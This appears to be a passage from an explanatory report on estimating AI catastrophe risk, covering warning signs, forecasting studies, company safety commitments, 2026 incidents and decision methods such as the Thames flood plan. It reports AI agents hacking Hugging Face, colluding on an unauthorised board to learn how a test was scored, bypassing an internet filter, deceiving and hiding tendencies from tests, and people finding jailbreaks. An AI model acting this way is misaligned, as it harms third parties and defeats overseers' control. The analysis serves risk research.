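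Researchers also disagree about what form a model should take. They can choose between fault trees, event trees, Bayesian networks and other structures, and results from teams that choose differently may be hard to compare. Many participants in the workshop welcomed this variety. If several models rank the same safety measure first, a government can have more confidence in that measure, even if the models' estimates of the loss differ. But agreement is weak evidence if all the models use the same experts and benchmarks. The problem is worse if the experts are AI systems, because they are similar to the systems whose risk they are estimating.

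Testing one step at a time is more promising. Researchers could give volunteers the last step of the ransomware attack in a safe laboratory, with AI help for half of them chosen at random. To distinguish a success rate of 0.2 from one of 0.4, by the standards of proof used earlier for the town's earthquakes, each group would need

(1.645 + 1.28)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6)/(0.4 − 0.2)² ≈ 86 people.

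It would take about 15 years of counting real attacks to distinguish a rate of 0.8 a year from 1.6, and the AI system would be long obsolete by then. A laboratory experiment with volunteers could show that one of the model's numbers is badly wrong, although a laboratory differs from a real company's network and volunteers may not behave like criminals.

### Misuse in known steps, and loss of control

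*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses Perrow's theory to separate linear risks, in which one step leads to the next, from non-linear ones, in which feedback and interactions between parts produce the harm. Traditional methods suit linear risks. They work best for familiar types of cybercrime, because investigators know the steps and attackers make many attempts every year. The paper also classes the misuse of AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as linear. But few people have attempted a mass-casualty attack with such weapons, and no public catalogue of the steps compares with the one for hackers. Models of these attacks may show which step AI makes easier, but their estimates of the yearly rate will be much less reliable.

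The methods also work poorly for attacks that nobody has yet tried. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateur hackers attacking a uranium-processing plant. If this has never happened, the number of attackers without AI is zero, and multiplying zero by any increase still gives zero. Experts would have to guess the number of attackers with AI without a baseline to work from.

Loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, fits worst. There is no record of past cases from which to calculate a rate, and it is unclear what should count as an attempt. Unlike a faulty pump, the system may also work against its safeguards. Suppose a company has three safeguards, each of which would miss 10% of attempts by an AI system to escape its control. If they fail independently, 1 attempt in 1,000 gets past all three. If the same deception defeats all of them, as the flood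 defeated both generators, 1 in 10 does. Nobody has the data to determine where the true rate lies between these figures, so the model's estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100.

Near-accidents may be more informative here than trees. If an AI system gets past one safeguard and another stops it, engineers can study how it got past the first and whether the same method would have defeated the others. That requires companies to report such events, including embarrassing ones. Workshop participants suggested an independent body to collect the reports, modelled on the one NASA runs for aviation. NASA's was set up because airlines hesitated to give information directly to their regulator. The reports would also have to reach other companies with similar systems, unlike the one from Davis-Besse, which failed to reach the operators at Three Mile Island.

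## Which warning signs of AI danger are tracked, and what happens when one appears?

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. (An agent is an AI system that carries out long tasks with software tools.) By then, researchers had been proposing warning signs of AI danger for years. But most of their proposals concerned what AI systems can do, and few specified how to respond when a sign appeared.

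### Milestones on which others depend

Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, looked for advances in AI that could give early warning of much larger ones, as canaries once warned coal miners of bad air. They were dissatisfied with surveys that ask experts to predict dates, because the answers differ widely and don't show what would change anyone's mind.

To find canaries, they start with a feared or hoped-for event and ask experts which milestones lie on the way to it. They advise asking experts only about their own fields. A machine-learning researcher can describe the limits of the methods she uses, and a psychologist can name human abilities that machines lack. Overcoming each limitation becomes a milestone. The experts then draw a map, with an arrow from A to B if progress on A would allow progress on B. The canaries are the milestones with many outgoing arrows and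 any bottleneck on the only route to something important.

One of their two illustrations is election manipulation. People who run online campaigns might report that voters stop replying once they notice they are talking to a bot. The bottleneck would then be the bot's command of language, which specialists would break down into smaller milestones. Sentiment analysis, which means detecting the mood of a text, might be a canary.

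The other example is AI that matches an average adult on the mental abilities needed for most paid work. Cremer and Whittlestone took the milestones from interviews with 25 experts but drew the arrows themselves, and they call the map far from definitive. Its three canaries are variable binding (which lets a system attach symbols to things and recombine them), flexible memory, and the ability to reason about things that cannot be seen, such as another person's intentions.

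None of the three came with a test or a threshold, so it is hard to say when, or whether, AI systems reached them. The map suggested that variable binding would make grammar and mathematical reasoning possible. AI systems now write grammatical prose, and OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). The systems either acquired variable binding without anyone raising an alarm or managed without it, so the canary gave no usable warning in either case.

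Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that one milestone may lead to the next too quickly for anyone to prepare, and that a map of the most useful milestones could help people who want to reach them sooner. They also suggest a low bar for calling something a canary, since they would rather watch a few irrelevant milestones than miss an important one. A low bar is sensible if the response is only closer study. But if the response is expensive, a very sensitive signal can be worse than none, as with the invented country's indicator.

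### Events that would change a forecast

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a search for nearer events that would change a long-term forecast. A conditional tree branches at each event and shows the forecast if the event happens and if it doesn't. Between May 2022 and October 2023, the researchers, who work with the Forecasting Research Institute, interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in short-term forecasting. Each estimated the probability that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100, then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change that estimate a lot. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions, most of them with detailed criteria.

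To rank the questions, they calculated how much each was expected to change a forecast. Let p be the present probability of catastrophe and q the probability that the sign appears. The probability of catastrophe becomes p₁ if the sign appears and p₀ if it does not. Entropy measures the uncertainty about a yes-or-no question:

H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x).

It is zero when x is 0 or 1 and highest when x is one half. The score is the expected fall in entropy:

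H(p) − qH(p₁) − (1 − q)H(p₀).

A question that settled whether the catastrophe will happen would get the maximum score, H(p), where p is the current probability of catastrophe. Suppose p is 1%. A sign that has a 10% chance of appearing and would raise the probability to 5% scores about 9% of the maximum. A sign that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of appearing and would raise it to 50% scores only about 3%. The second sign would be far more alarming, but it scores lower because it is so unlikely to appear.

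McCaslin and colleagues call this score the value of information, but it measures changes in belief rather than improvements in decisions, so a sign can score highly even if nobody would act on it.

Eight superforecasters and eleven experts rated a selection of the questions. The superforecasters' initial estimates of extinction risk averaged 0.25%, and the experts' averaged 16.8%. The table shows the average factor by which each group would multiply its estimate if the sign appeared.

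| Sign | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030, AI systems shut many people out of their money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 13.4 | 1.9 |
| By 2030, investigators or developers conclude that a leading company's AI system behaved deceptively | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| By 2050, developers try to shut down an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 2.4 | 1.4 |

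The average factor of 13.4 should be treated with caution. A forecaster who gives a sign a probability of q cannot consistently multiply her estimate of the probability of catastrophe by more than 1/q when the sign appears, because the catastrophes that follow the sign are only some of the possible catastrophes. The superforecasters gave this sign an average probability of 16%, which would allow a factor of about 6. The higher average must come from forecasters who thought the sign much less likely, or from inconsistent answers. McCaslin and colleagues say that one strong opinion raised the sign's score, and that many forecasters at first gave answers that broke the rules of probability.

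The forecasts also changed when none of the listed signs had appeared. In a later survey of seven superforecasters, the average estimate of extinction risk was 0.94%, because two of them had roughly quadrupled their estimates. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that news in the intervening months, or simply thinking through scenarios, may explain this. A change that large makes it hard to trust small differences between the scores.

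Questions from the interviews that were due to resolve by 2030 were still, on average, nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites. But the same few superforecasters supplied all the ratings, and nobody yet knows whether they would change their minds as they said they would. The researchers suggest asking them again from 2030.

### How the signs have fared

The sign about deception has arguably appeared already. One of its criteria is that a leading company publicly reports "deceptive" behaviour by one of its most advanced systems. In September 2024, a month after *Conditional Trees* came out, OpenAI reported in the system card for its model o1-preview that an automated monitor had flagged about 0.8% of the model's answers to test prompts as deceptive. The expert who proposed the sign had in mind something more serious, a system that did harm after its release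 and turned out not to have done so by mistake. But a superforecaster who followed the written criteria would have had to triple her estimate because of that report.

The warning sign about power-seeking may also have appeared, 24 years before its deadline. OpenAI's agents hacked a real company, and the criteria count autonomous hacking as power-seeking. But the criteria also require the developer to try to "disable or destroy" the system, and it is debatable whether containing some agents and pausing some training qualifies. In October 2024, the 12 forecasters who had answered Metaculus' *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down* put the chance at 70%.

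Revenue is on course so far. Sherwood News' *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue more than tripled in a year, from $6 billion to over $20 billion. This figure covers only one company, and revenue would have to keep doubling until 2030 to stay on course.

McCaslin and colleagues put a lot of work into interviews, question-writing and ratings, and hoped language models could do some of it. In *CruxBench*, Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can pick informative events. They gave eight models 293 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on current events. For each question, a model had to propose an event that would be settled within a given 30-day period. The researchers then compared the betting odds in the day before and the day after that event. The three best models did only slightly better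 than choosing moments at random, and the others did no better. More capable models scored higher, so performance may improve. But the test relied on short-term changes in a betting market, and nothing comparable exists for the risk of an AI catastrophe.

### What researchers and companies watch in 2026

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, recommend following several imperfect indicators at once. They suggest that governments should drop plans that assume slow progress once AI either completes software projects of several weeks on its own or automates more than half of AI research. Language models drafted most of this RAND report, and human researchers directed and checked it.

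The best-known indicator of capabilities comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to a model. It then fits a curve for the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person t hours:

chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β).

The model's time horizon, h, is the length of task it completes half the time, and β determines how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon completes four-hour tasks 80% of the time.

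*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, a horizon of 214 minutes, though METR later corrected recent values downward by up to 20%. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. To measure a model's horizon, it needs enough tasks that the model fails about half the time, and it has few of these left for the best models. A two-week software project takes about 80 working hours, so METR's current tasks could not show that a model had passed the first of RAND's thresholds.

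Dangerous tendencies concern what a system does without being asked. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra in simulated computer networks, with OpenAI's filters against cyberattacks switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) reports that in 29.2% of runs the model completed an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its task, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The increase does not necessarily mean that Astra is more inclined to attack, because completing an attack also takes skill. Some models can also tell when they are being tested and may then behave differently.

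Outsiders learn about incidents largely from what companies disclose. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases of hacking by its models by 9 September 2026. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) covers the first three, which happened in badly configured tests going back to April. The number of known incidents can therefore jump when a company searches its old records, even if its models have not become more dangerous.

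The AI Security Institute tests safeguards by having its experts look for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to answer almost any forbidden question on a subject. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), finding one for questions about biological weapons took about ten minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. The institute still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. Repeating this measurement could help replace Murray and colleagues' assumption that attackers always get round safeguards. But it covers people who misuse a model, whereas the incidents of 2026 involved agents that got out of their test environments.

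Finally, some indicators track the pressures that could make developers less careful or leave them less time. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that the share of its own AI research that its model Claude "leads" under human supervision rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. That is about halfway to RAND's second threshold, although RAND's definition may differ. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind this estimate, and outsiders cannot easily repeat them. Sarma and colleagues consider the automation of AI research the most relevant leading indicator of sudden gains in capability, but they expect companies to hesitate to share such figures with competitors and regulators.

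Competition is harder to measure, but spending is a rough guide. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest $725 billion in 2026, a 77% increase in a year according to Tom's Hardware. This shows how much the companies have at stake, but not whether any of them has shortened a safety test to keep up.

### If a model can do this, the safeguards must be ready

In an if-then commitment, an AI developer commits in advance to having certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, and to delaying the model if the safeguards aren't ready. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) calls such a capability a tripwire. One example is the ability to guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. A developer whose model had this ability would have to make sure that users could not easily get such help. By the end of 2024,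 Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published detailed frameworks of this kind, but they had explained little about how they chose the capability thresholds.

Karnofsky proposes five criteria for a good tripwire capability. There should be a plausible account of how the capability would lead to harm. The safeguards it triggers should be difficult to adopt, because a company can adopt easy ones immediately. The possible harm should be very large; he looked for a real chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. The description of the capability should be precise enough to guide the design of a test. And the capability should be one that might arrive fairly soon.

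The fourth criterion led Karnofsky to what he calls limit evals, the hardest tests that anyone could practically run. Most tests in 2024 were much easier than the dangerous tasks they were meant to warn about. A model that cannot answer exam questions about biological weapons surely cannot guide a novice through making one, so a low score is reassuring. But a high score is only weak evidence that the model can do so, because answering questions is much easier than guiding someone through months of laboratory work. A limit eval might have a model guide an amateur through a harmless task that is just as difficult. If the model succeeds, Karnofsky thinks its developer should assume the model may well have the dangerous capability, since no harder test is practical.

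His six candidate tripwires cover help with chemical and biological weapons (for novices and for states), stronger cyberattacks by states, faster discovery of software flaws, much cheaper mass persuasion, and the automation of AI research. All six are capabilities, so a company that adopted the whole list would still have no rule for responding when an agent escapes from a test.

The criteria also don't address whether a company will keep its word. Karnofsky sets aside enforcement, transparency and accountability as separate problems, and they soon became important. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped that pledge in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new version, it would not pause if it lacked a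 significant lead over its competitors.

A serious argument for this change is that if one company stops while others continue, dangerous systems may arrive almost as soon, and the companies that continue may be the less careful ones. But the new condition makes a pause least likely when the race is close, which is also when companies are under most pressure to cut corners. The change also showed that a company can withdraw a voluntary commitment before having to honour it, so a government cannot rely on one as it would on a law.

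### From July to September 2026

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, during a test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

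OpenAI had a threshold for dangerous hacking skills but no published threshold for an event like this. On 18 August it announced that it had paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, August 2026). Its plan to rewrite its safety rules suggests that the existing ones had not settled what to do.

OpenAI's response to Astra's hacking skills was closer to one planned in advance. Its *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, defines "High" and "Critical" levels of capability. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI was to halt further development until it had specified them. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that on 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and that it paused any internal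 work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

On 1 September OpenAI declared Astra its first Critical model for cyberattacks, and it began releasing the model two days later. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026), the public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers was to get the full capabilities. The framework had already set the threshold and required safeguards, but OpenAI worked out the controls that summer and judged for itself whether they were sufficient. Crossing the threshold led to a short delay and a restricted release. The Critical rating also came late as a warning, since OpenAI's agents had broken into a real company seven weeks earlier.

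Anthropic improvised too. It said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It did this six months after dropping its general pledge to pause. A company can evidently stop some of its work without a pledge, but this pause was much narrower than the one Anthropic had promised.

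The broadest pause followed an incident with less visible harm. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got past a filter that restricted its internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped that training run. By 25 September it had also announced a pause in all other training and testing of its most capable models, and in their use with software tools, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards, but it gave no measurable threshold that outsiders could check.

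OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its tasks in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). This is the clearest case of a dangerous tendency stopping a release, but OpenAI had not published in advance how reliably a model had to stay within those limits to be released.

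Improvised responses have advantages. Nobody could have written a sensible rule in 2024 for 1,200 agents sharing a message board, and OpenAI acted within days in September. But a company that decides how to respond only after the event may do nothing, and its competitors cannot predict what it will do. A rule could set the first step in advance and leave the rest open. For example, it could require a company to stop a training run and notify an outside body whenever an agent reaches a computer it was not allowed to use.

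Governments had fewer responses ready. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary, legally unenforceable agreement on internal controls and outside auditors, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps...*.

### Will the warnings be clear enough?

The events of 2026 support some optimism. Agents misbehaved in ways that investigators could reconstruct, and two leading companies gave up weeks of work in response. The warnings may even have made the world safer, since an incident can be evidence that AI is more dangerous than people thought and still reduce the danger by prompting a response. In the Forecasting Research Institute's conditional-trees study, experts thought extinction more likely after a warning shot. When the institute summarised the study online, a reader asked why, since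 the shock might lead governments to act. The institute replied that the answer may depend on the kind of warning. In another of its studies, worried experts said that incidents with many deaths or great damage would lower their estimates of the risk, mostly because people would respond.

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI, expected advanced AI to produce warning signs, but never one that would let everyone know it was acceptable to act. He cited a 1960s experiment in which smoke seeped into a room where people were filling in forms. Three quarters of those who sat alone reported it, but only one in ten did so when two actors in the room ignored it. People who see smoke watch how others react, but when a fire alarm sounds, everyone knows that it is acceptable to leave.

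The reactions in September 2026 partly support his claim. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed (ANI, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...*). But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*). Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press.

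People can reasonably disagree like this. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 22 people who looked together for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. The worried group put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Neither group changed its estimate much during the study, and even one of the best questions they found was expected to close only about 5% of the gap. Suppose a warning is ten times as likely to appear if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. By Bayes' theorem, it should raise the worried group's estimate from 20% to 71%, and the sceptics' from 0.12% to 1.2%. Even after updating correctly, the sceptics might still see no reason for an expensive pause.

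A clear warning may also come too late for slow institutions. OpenAI first treated a model as having High capability for cyberattacks in February 2026, as a precaution, and declared one Critical less than seven months later. New York finalised the RAISE Act, its law on advanced AI, by April 2026, but the law takes effect only in January 2027. Companies can respond faster, although they have more to lose by stopping.

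The hardest case is a system that hides its dangerous tendencies until it is too capable to stop. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, and a test detects 90% of dangerous models and never raises a false alarm. If the test finds nothing, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to about 1%. If dangerous models can hide from the test so that it detects only 20% of them, the chance falls only to about 8%. Nobody knows which detection rate is more accurate for the most capable systems. Although the July attack was not hidden, OpenAI took a week to trace it to its own agents, and did so after the victim had announced the attack.

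## What can be done when even the yearly probability is disputed?

Suppose a precaution against an AI catastrophe is worth its price only if the risk is above 1%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the worried group put the risk at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. A government would therefore pay for the precaution if it believed the worried group, but not if it believed the sceptics.

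A critic of risk assessment could reply that both figures are guesses. There are no past cases to count and no record of failed parts like the one reactor engineers had, so the hazard rate may be little more than somebody's intuition, and any calculation based on it would be no more reliable. Researchers call it deep uncertainty when experts cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model used to calculate them. For AI, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dark Speculation* that nobody can even list all the events that would need a probability.

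*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that risk managers often have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. That is correct, but a government still needs a way to choose when its experts' estimates differ by a factor of more than 100.

### When the calculation may be wrong

Very small probabilities have a problem of their own. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Strictly, the report gives that chance only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

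P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose the argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and the catastrophe has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The last term is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all the risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong, so making the same calculation more precise would hardly help.

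A guess of one in 1,000 is at the low end of an estimate cited by Ord and colleagues, that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them got the scrutiny that the top journals get. Ord and colleagues distinguish errors of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin's error was one of theory. He greatly underestimated the Earth's age because nobody in his day knew that radioactivity heats it. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction of lithium-7, and the explosion yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 to a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric.

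Their main example is the particle collider. Before a collider at Brookhaven in New York State started up, some people feared it might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole planet. Physicists used an argument of about 30 steps to calculate that the risk was below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of a flaw somewhere in the argument would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

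The safety case did contain a flaw. It relied partly on the Earth having survived billions of years of natural collisions, but observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected calculation gave an even lower risk, below one in a trillion per year, so a flawed argument for safety is not evidence of danger. The formula also depends heavily on P(X | not A), the least certain number in it. If that number is one in a million instead of one in 1,000, the total in the example falls to two in a billion. Ord and colleagues admit that few people have any idea what it should be for a collider, but think that whoever wants to run the machine should have to defend a low value.

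Someone could use the same reasoning to forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that dropping one won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that no plausible mechanism links dropping the pencil to disaster, so not dropping it is just as likely to cause one and the two risks cancel out.

One suggested remedy is to rely on several independent arguments. A later safety study of the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva argued that tiny black holes would evaporate. If they did not, they would probably keep an electric charge, so the Earth would have stopped any made by cosmic rays, and it has come to no harm. If they were both stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to matter or have already destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. If each of three arguments had an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. Michelangelo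 Mangano, a physicist who co-wrote the study, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), but no real argument is reliable enough to support a number that small.

Allowing for errors in the reasoning behind an estimate tends to raise tiny estimates, which can hardly go any lower, but it can reduce high ones. If the worried group's view of AI has a one-in-three chance of being wrong, and the risk would be 1% in that case, their estimate should fall from 20% to about 14%.

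### Choosing a policy without choosing a model

A government can use robust decision-making to choose a policy without settling which model is right. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND set out the method in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts simulate a proposed policy under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions and look for the conditions in which it fails. They then revise the policy and test it again. They want a policy that performs acceptably under almost all the combinations, even if some other policy would be best under each particular model.

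Suppose experts disagree about whether a catastrophe costing 1,000 units has a yearly chance of 0.1%, 1% or 5%. Light protection costs 3 units a year and halves the loss, while heavy protection costs 15 and cuts it by 90%. The table gives the expected yearly cost of each policy, including the cost of protection. A policy's regret is how much more it is expected to cost than the best policy at the same probability.

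| Policy | If the chance is 0.1% | If it is 1% | If it is 5% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 1 | 10 | 50 | 30 |
| Light protection | 3.5 | 8 | 28 | 8 |
| Heavy protection | 15.1 | 16 | 20 | 14.1 |

Light protection is best under only one of the three models, but it is not very far from the best under the other two. It is the cheapest policy for any yearly probability between 0.6% and 3%, so experts whose estimates differ by a factor of five could still all recommend it. A government may therefore only need to know whether the probability is above or below the few values at which the cheapest policy changes.

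The result depends on which models the analysts include. If they add an expert who believes the chance is 20%, light protection would cost 103 under her model and heavy protection 35. The largest regret for light protection then rises to 68, and heavy protection becomes the robust choice. Leaving her out amounts to giving her view a probability of zero, so the dispute about probabilities becomes a dispute about whom to include.

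The method is more useful for finding out what to watch. RAND researchers applied it to the long-term plan of a water agency east of Los Angeles. The plan did badly mainly when the climate became much drier, imported water ran short and less rain soaked into the ground, all at once. The agency could start measuring each of these three conditions without knowing how likely they were to occur together.

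### How much worse is a slightly bigger shock?

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about rare events, would leave the probability out. In *Antifragile* (2012), he argues that it is much easier to tell whether something is fragile than to predict the event that will break it. He considers something fragile if the harm it suffers grows faster than the size of the shock.

Take two riverside towns that would each suffer £10 million of damage from a 5-metre tide. In one of them, a 4-metre tide would do £2 million of damage and a 6-metre tide £90 million. The other town has raised its houses, and the figures there are £8 million and £14 million. A simple measure of fragility is the average damage from the smaller and larger tides, minus the damage from the middle one:

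(damage at 4 m + damage at 6 m)/2 − damage at 5 m.

This gives £36 million for one town and £1 million for the town with raised houses. An engineer can calculate both figures without knowing how often any of these tides occurs. The test also includes shocks somewhat larger than those on record, which guards against what Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the habit of treating the worst event so far as the worst possible.

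But the measure does not show how much to spend. A council with money for either flood walls or fire engines has to judge whether floods or fires are more likely. Testing the towns against tides of 4 to 6 metres, rather than 60, also requires a judgement about which tides are plausible. Taleb's approach therefore needs some knowledge of probability, though much less than an ordinary risk assessment does.

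### The Thames defences

Planners who use adaptive pathways take the steps needed soon, keep several later options open, and decide in advance which observations would make them switch.

London's flood defences are a leading example. The Thames Estuary can flood when a storm surge coincides with a high tide. The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates in east London, works with 330 km of walls, embankments and smaller gates to protect 1.42 million people, according to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021). Nobody knows how fast the sea will rise. The agency's 2012 plan assumed 90 cm by 2100 but allowed for up to 2.7 metres, according to its *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016).

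The agency reviews ten indicators every five years, including sea level, extreme water levels, river flows, the condition of the walls, the number of times the Barrier closes and the number of people at risk. It updates the whole plan every ten years. The table compares the original deadlines with those in the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*.

| Action | Plan of 2012 | Update of 2023 |
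|---|---|---|
| Raise the defences downstream of the Barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise the defences upstream of the Barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Decide how to upgrade or replace the Barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the upgraded or new Barrier working | 2070 | 2070 |

In its 2021 review, the agency kept the planned wall height for each phase and proposed changing only the dates. If the sea rises faster, London gets the same wall sooner, so the plan doesn't depend on a single forecast from 2012 being correct. Because walls take years to plan and build, the agency sets the dates from projections of sea level rather than waiting for the tide gauge to reach a certain mark. It compares the projections with the gauge at each review.

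A short calculation shows why observation alone would be too late. Suppose a wall is high enough until the sea has risen by h, the sea is rising at a rate r, and raising the wall takes L years. Work has to start when the rise reaches

h − rL.

If h is 50 cm and L is 15 years, work must start at about 45 cm when the sea rises by 3.6 mm a year, but at 27.5 cm when it rises by 15 mm a year. The planners need a good forecast for the next 15 years, which is much easier to make than one for 2100.

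Observations already show the sea rising faster. At Southend, near the mouth of the estuary, it rose by an average of about 1.4 mm a year between 1911 and 2018, but by 3.6 mm a year from 1990 onwards. The number of Barrier closures shows no significant trend, because tides and weather vary so much from year to year. The Barrier closed 50 times in the year to mid-2014, but five times or fewer in most years. A planner who counted only closures would have missed the accelerating sea-level rise that contributes to them.

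Frequent closures also wear out the Barrier and leave less time for maintenance. The agency has set a limit of 50 closures a year on average. The Barrier has to close when a tide would overtop the walls upstream, so raising those walls lets more high tides pass with the gates open. The 2021 review suggested raising them earlier, because the agency had adopted a higher projection of sea-level rise and a higher starting level for spring tides, and the 2023 update brought the deadline forward by 15 years.

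In the 2023 update, the agency also allowed 10 to 15 years to plan the downstream upgrades, instead of five. The deadline is still 2040, so planning has to begin between 2025 and 2030 instead of in 2035. The agency found that the costs and benefits of the barrier options had become much closer, so it kept all of the options under consideration, including a new barrier further downstream and areas for storing floodwater.

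The plan still depends on people doing the work. The agency maintains only 12% of the estuary's fixed defences by number, or 39% by length, and landowners and other organisations look after the rest. In London, an 1879 law lets the agency force an owner to repair a wall, but it has no express power to do so elsewhere. In 2021, 97.5% of the defences met their target condition, down from 98.6% five years earlier.

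### Catastrophe stories for insurers

AI has no equivalent of the Southend tide gauge, and nobody has yet thought of many of the possible harms. Carpenter and colleagues want a deliberate effort to identify them. They borrow from an American terrorism insurance programme, in which the Treasury has asked insurers what they would lose if a car bomb containing radioactive caesium exploded at a certain street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a given Tuesday. The bombing is imaginary but specific enough for an insurer to look up which of its customers are in the path of the dust.

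Under one proposal for AI risks, a group would write detailed stories of catastrophes, such as one in which a terrorist uses an AI system to help make a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway. A separate group, made up of insurance underwriters, would estimate how likely each catastrophe is and what it would cost. An agency would combine these estimates with data on real events, publish the result and commission the next story.

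Separating the writers from the underwriters is the best part of the design, because a vivid story can seem more likely than it is. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in the 1980s that people often rate a detailed scenario as more probable than one of its own parts, though it can't be. The underwriters would also have to price a class of similar events, since the chance of a bomb on that corner at exactly 11 a.m. is practically zero.

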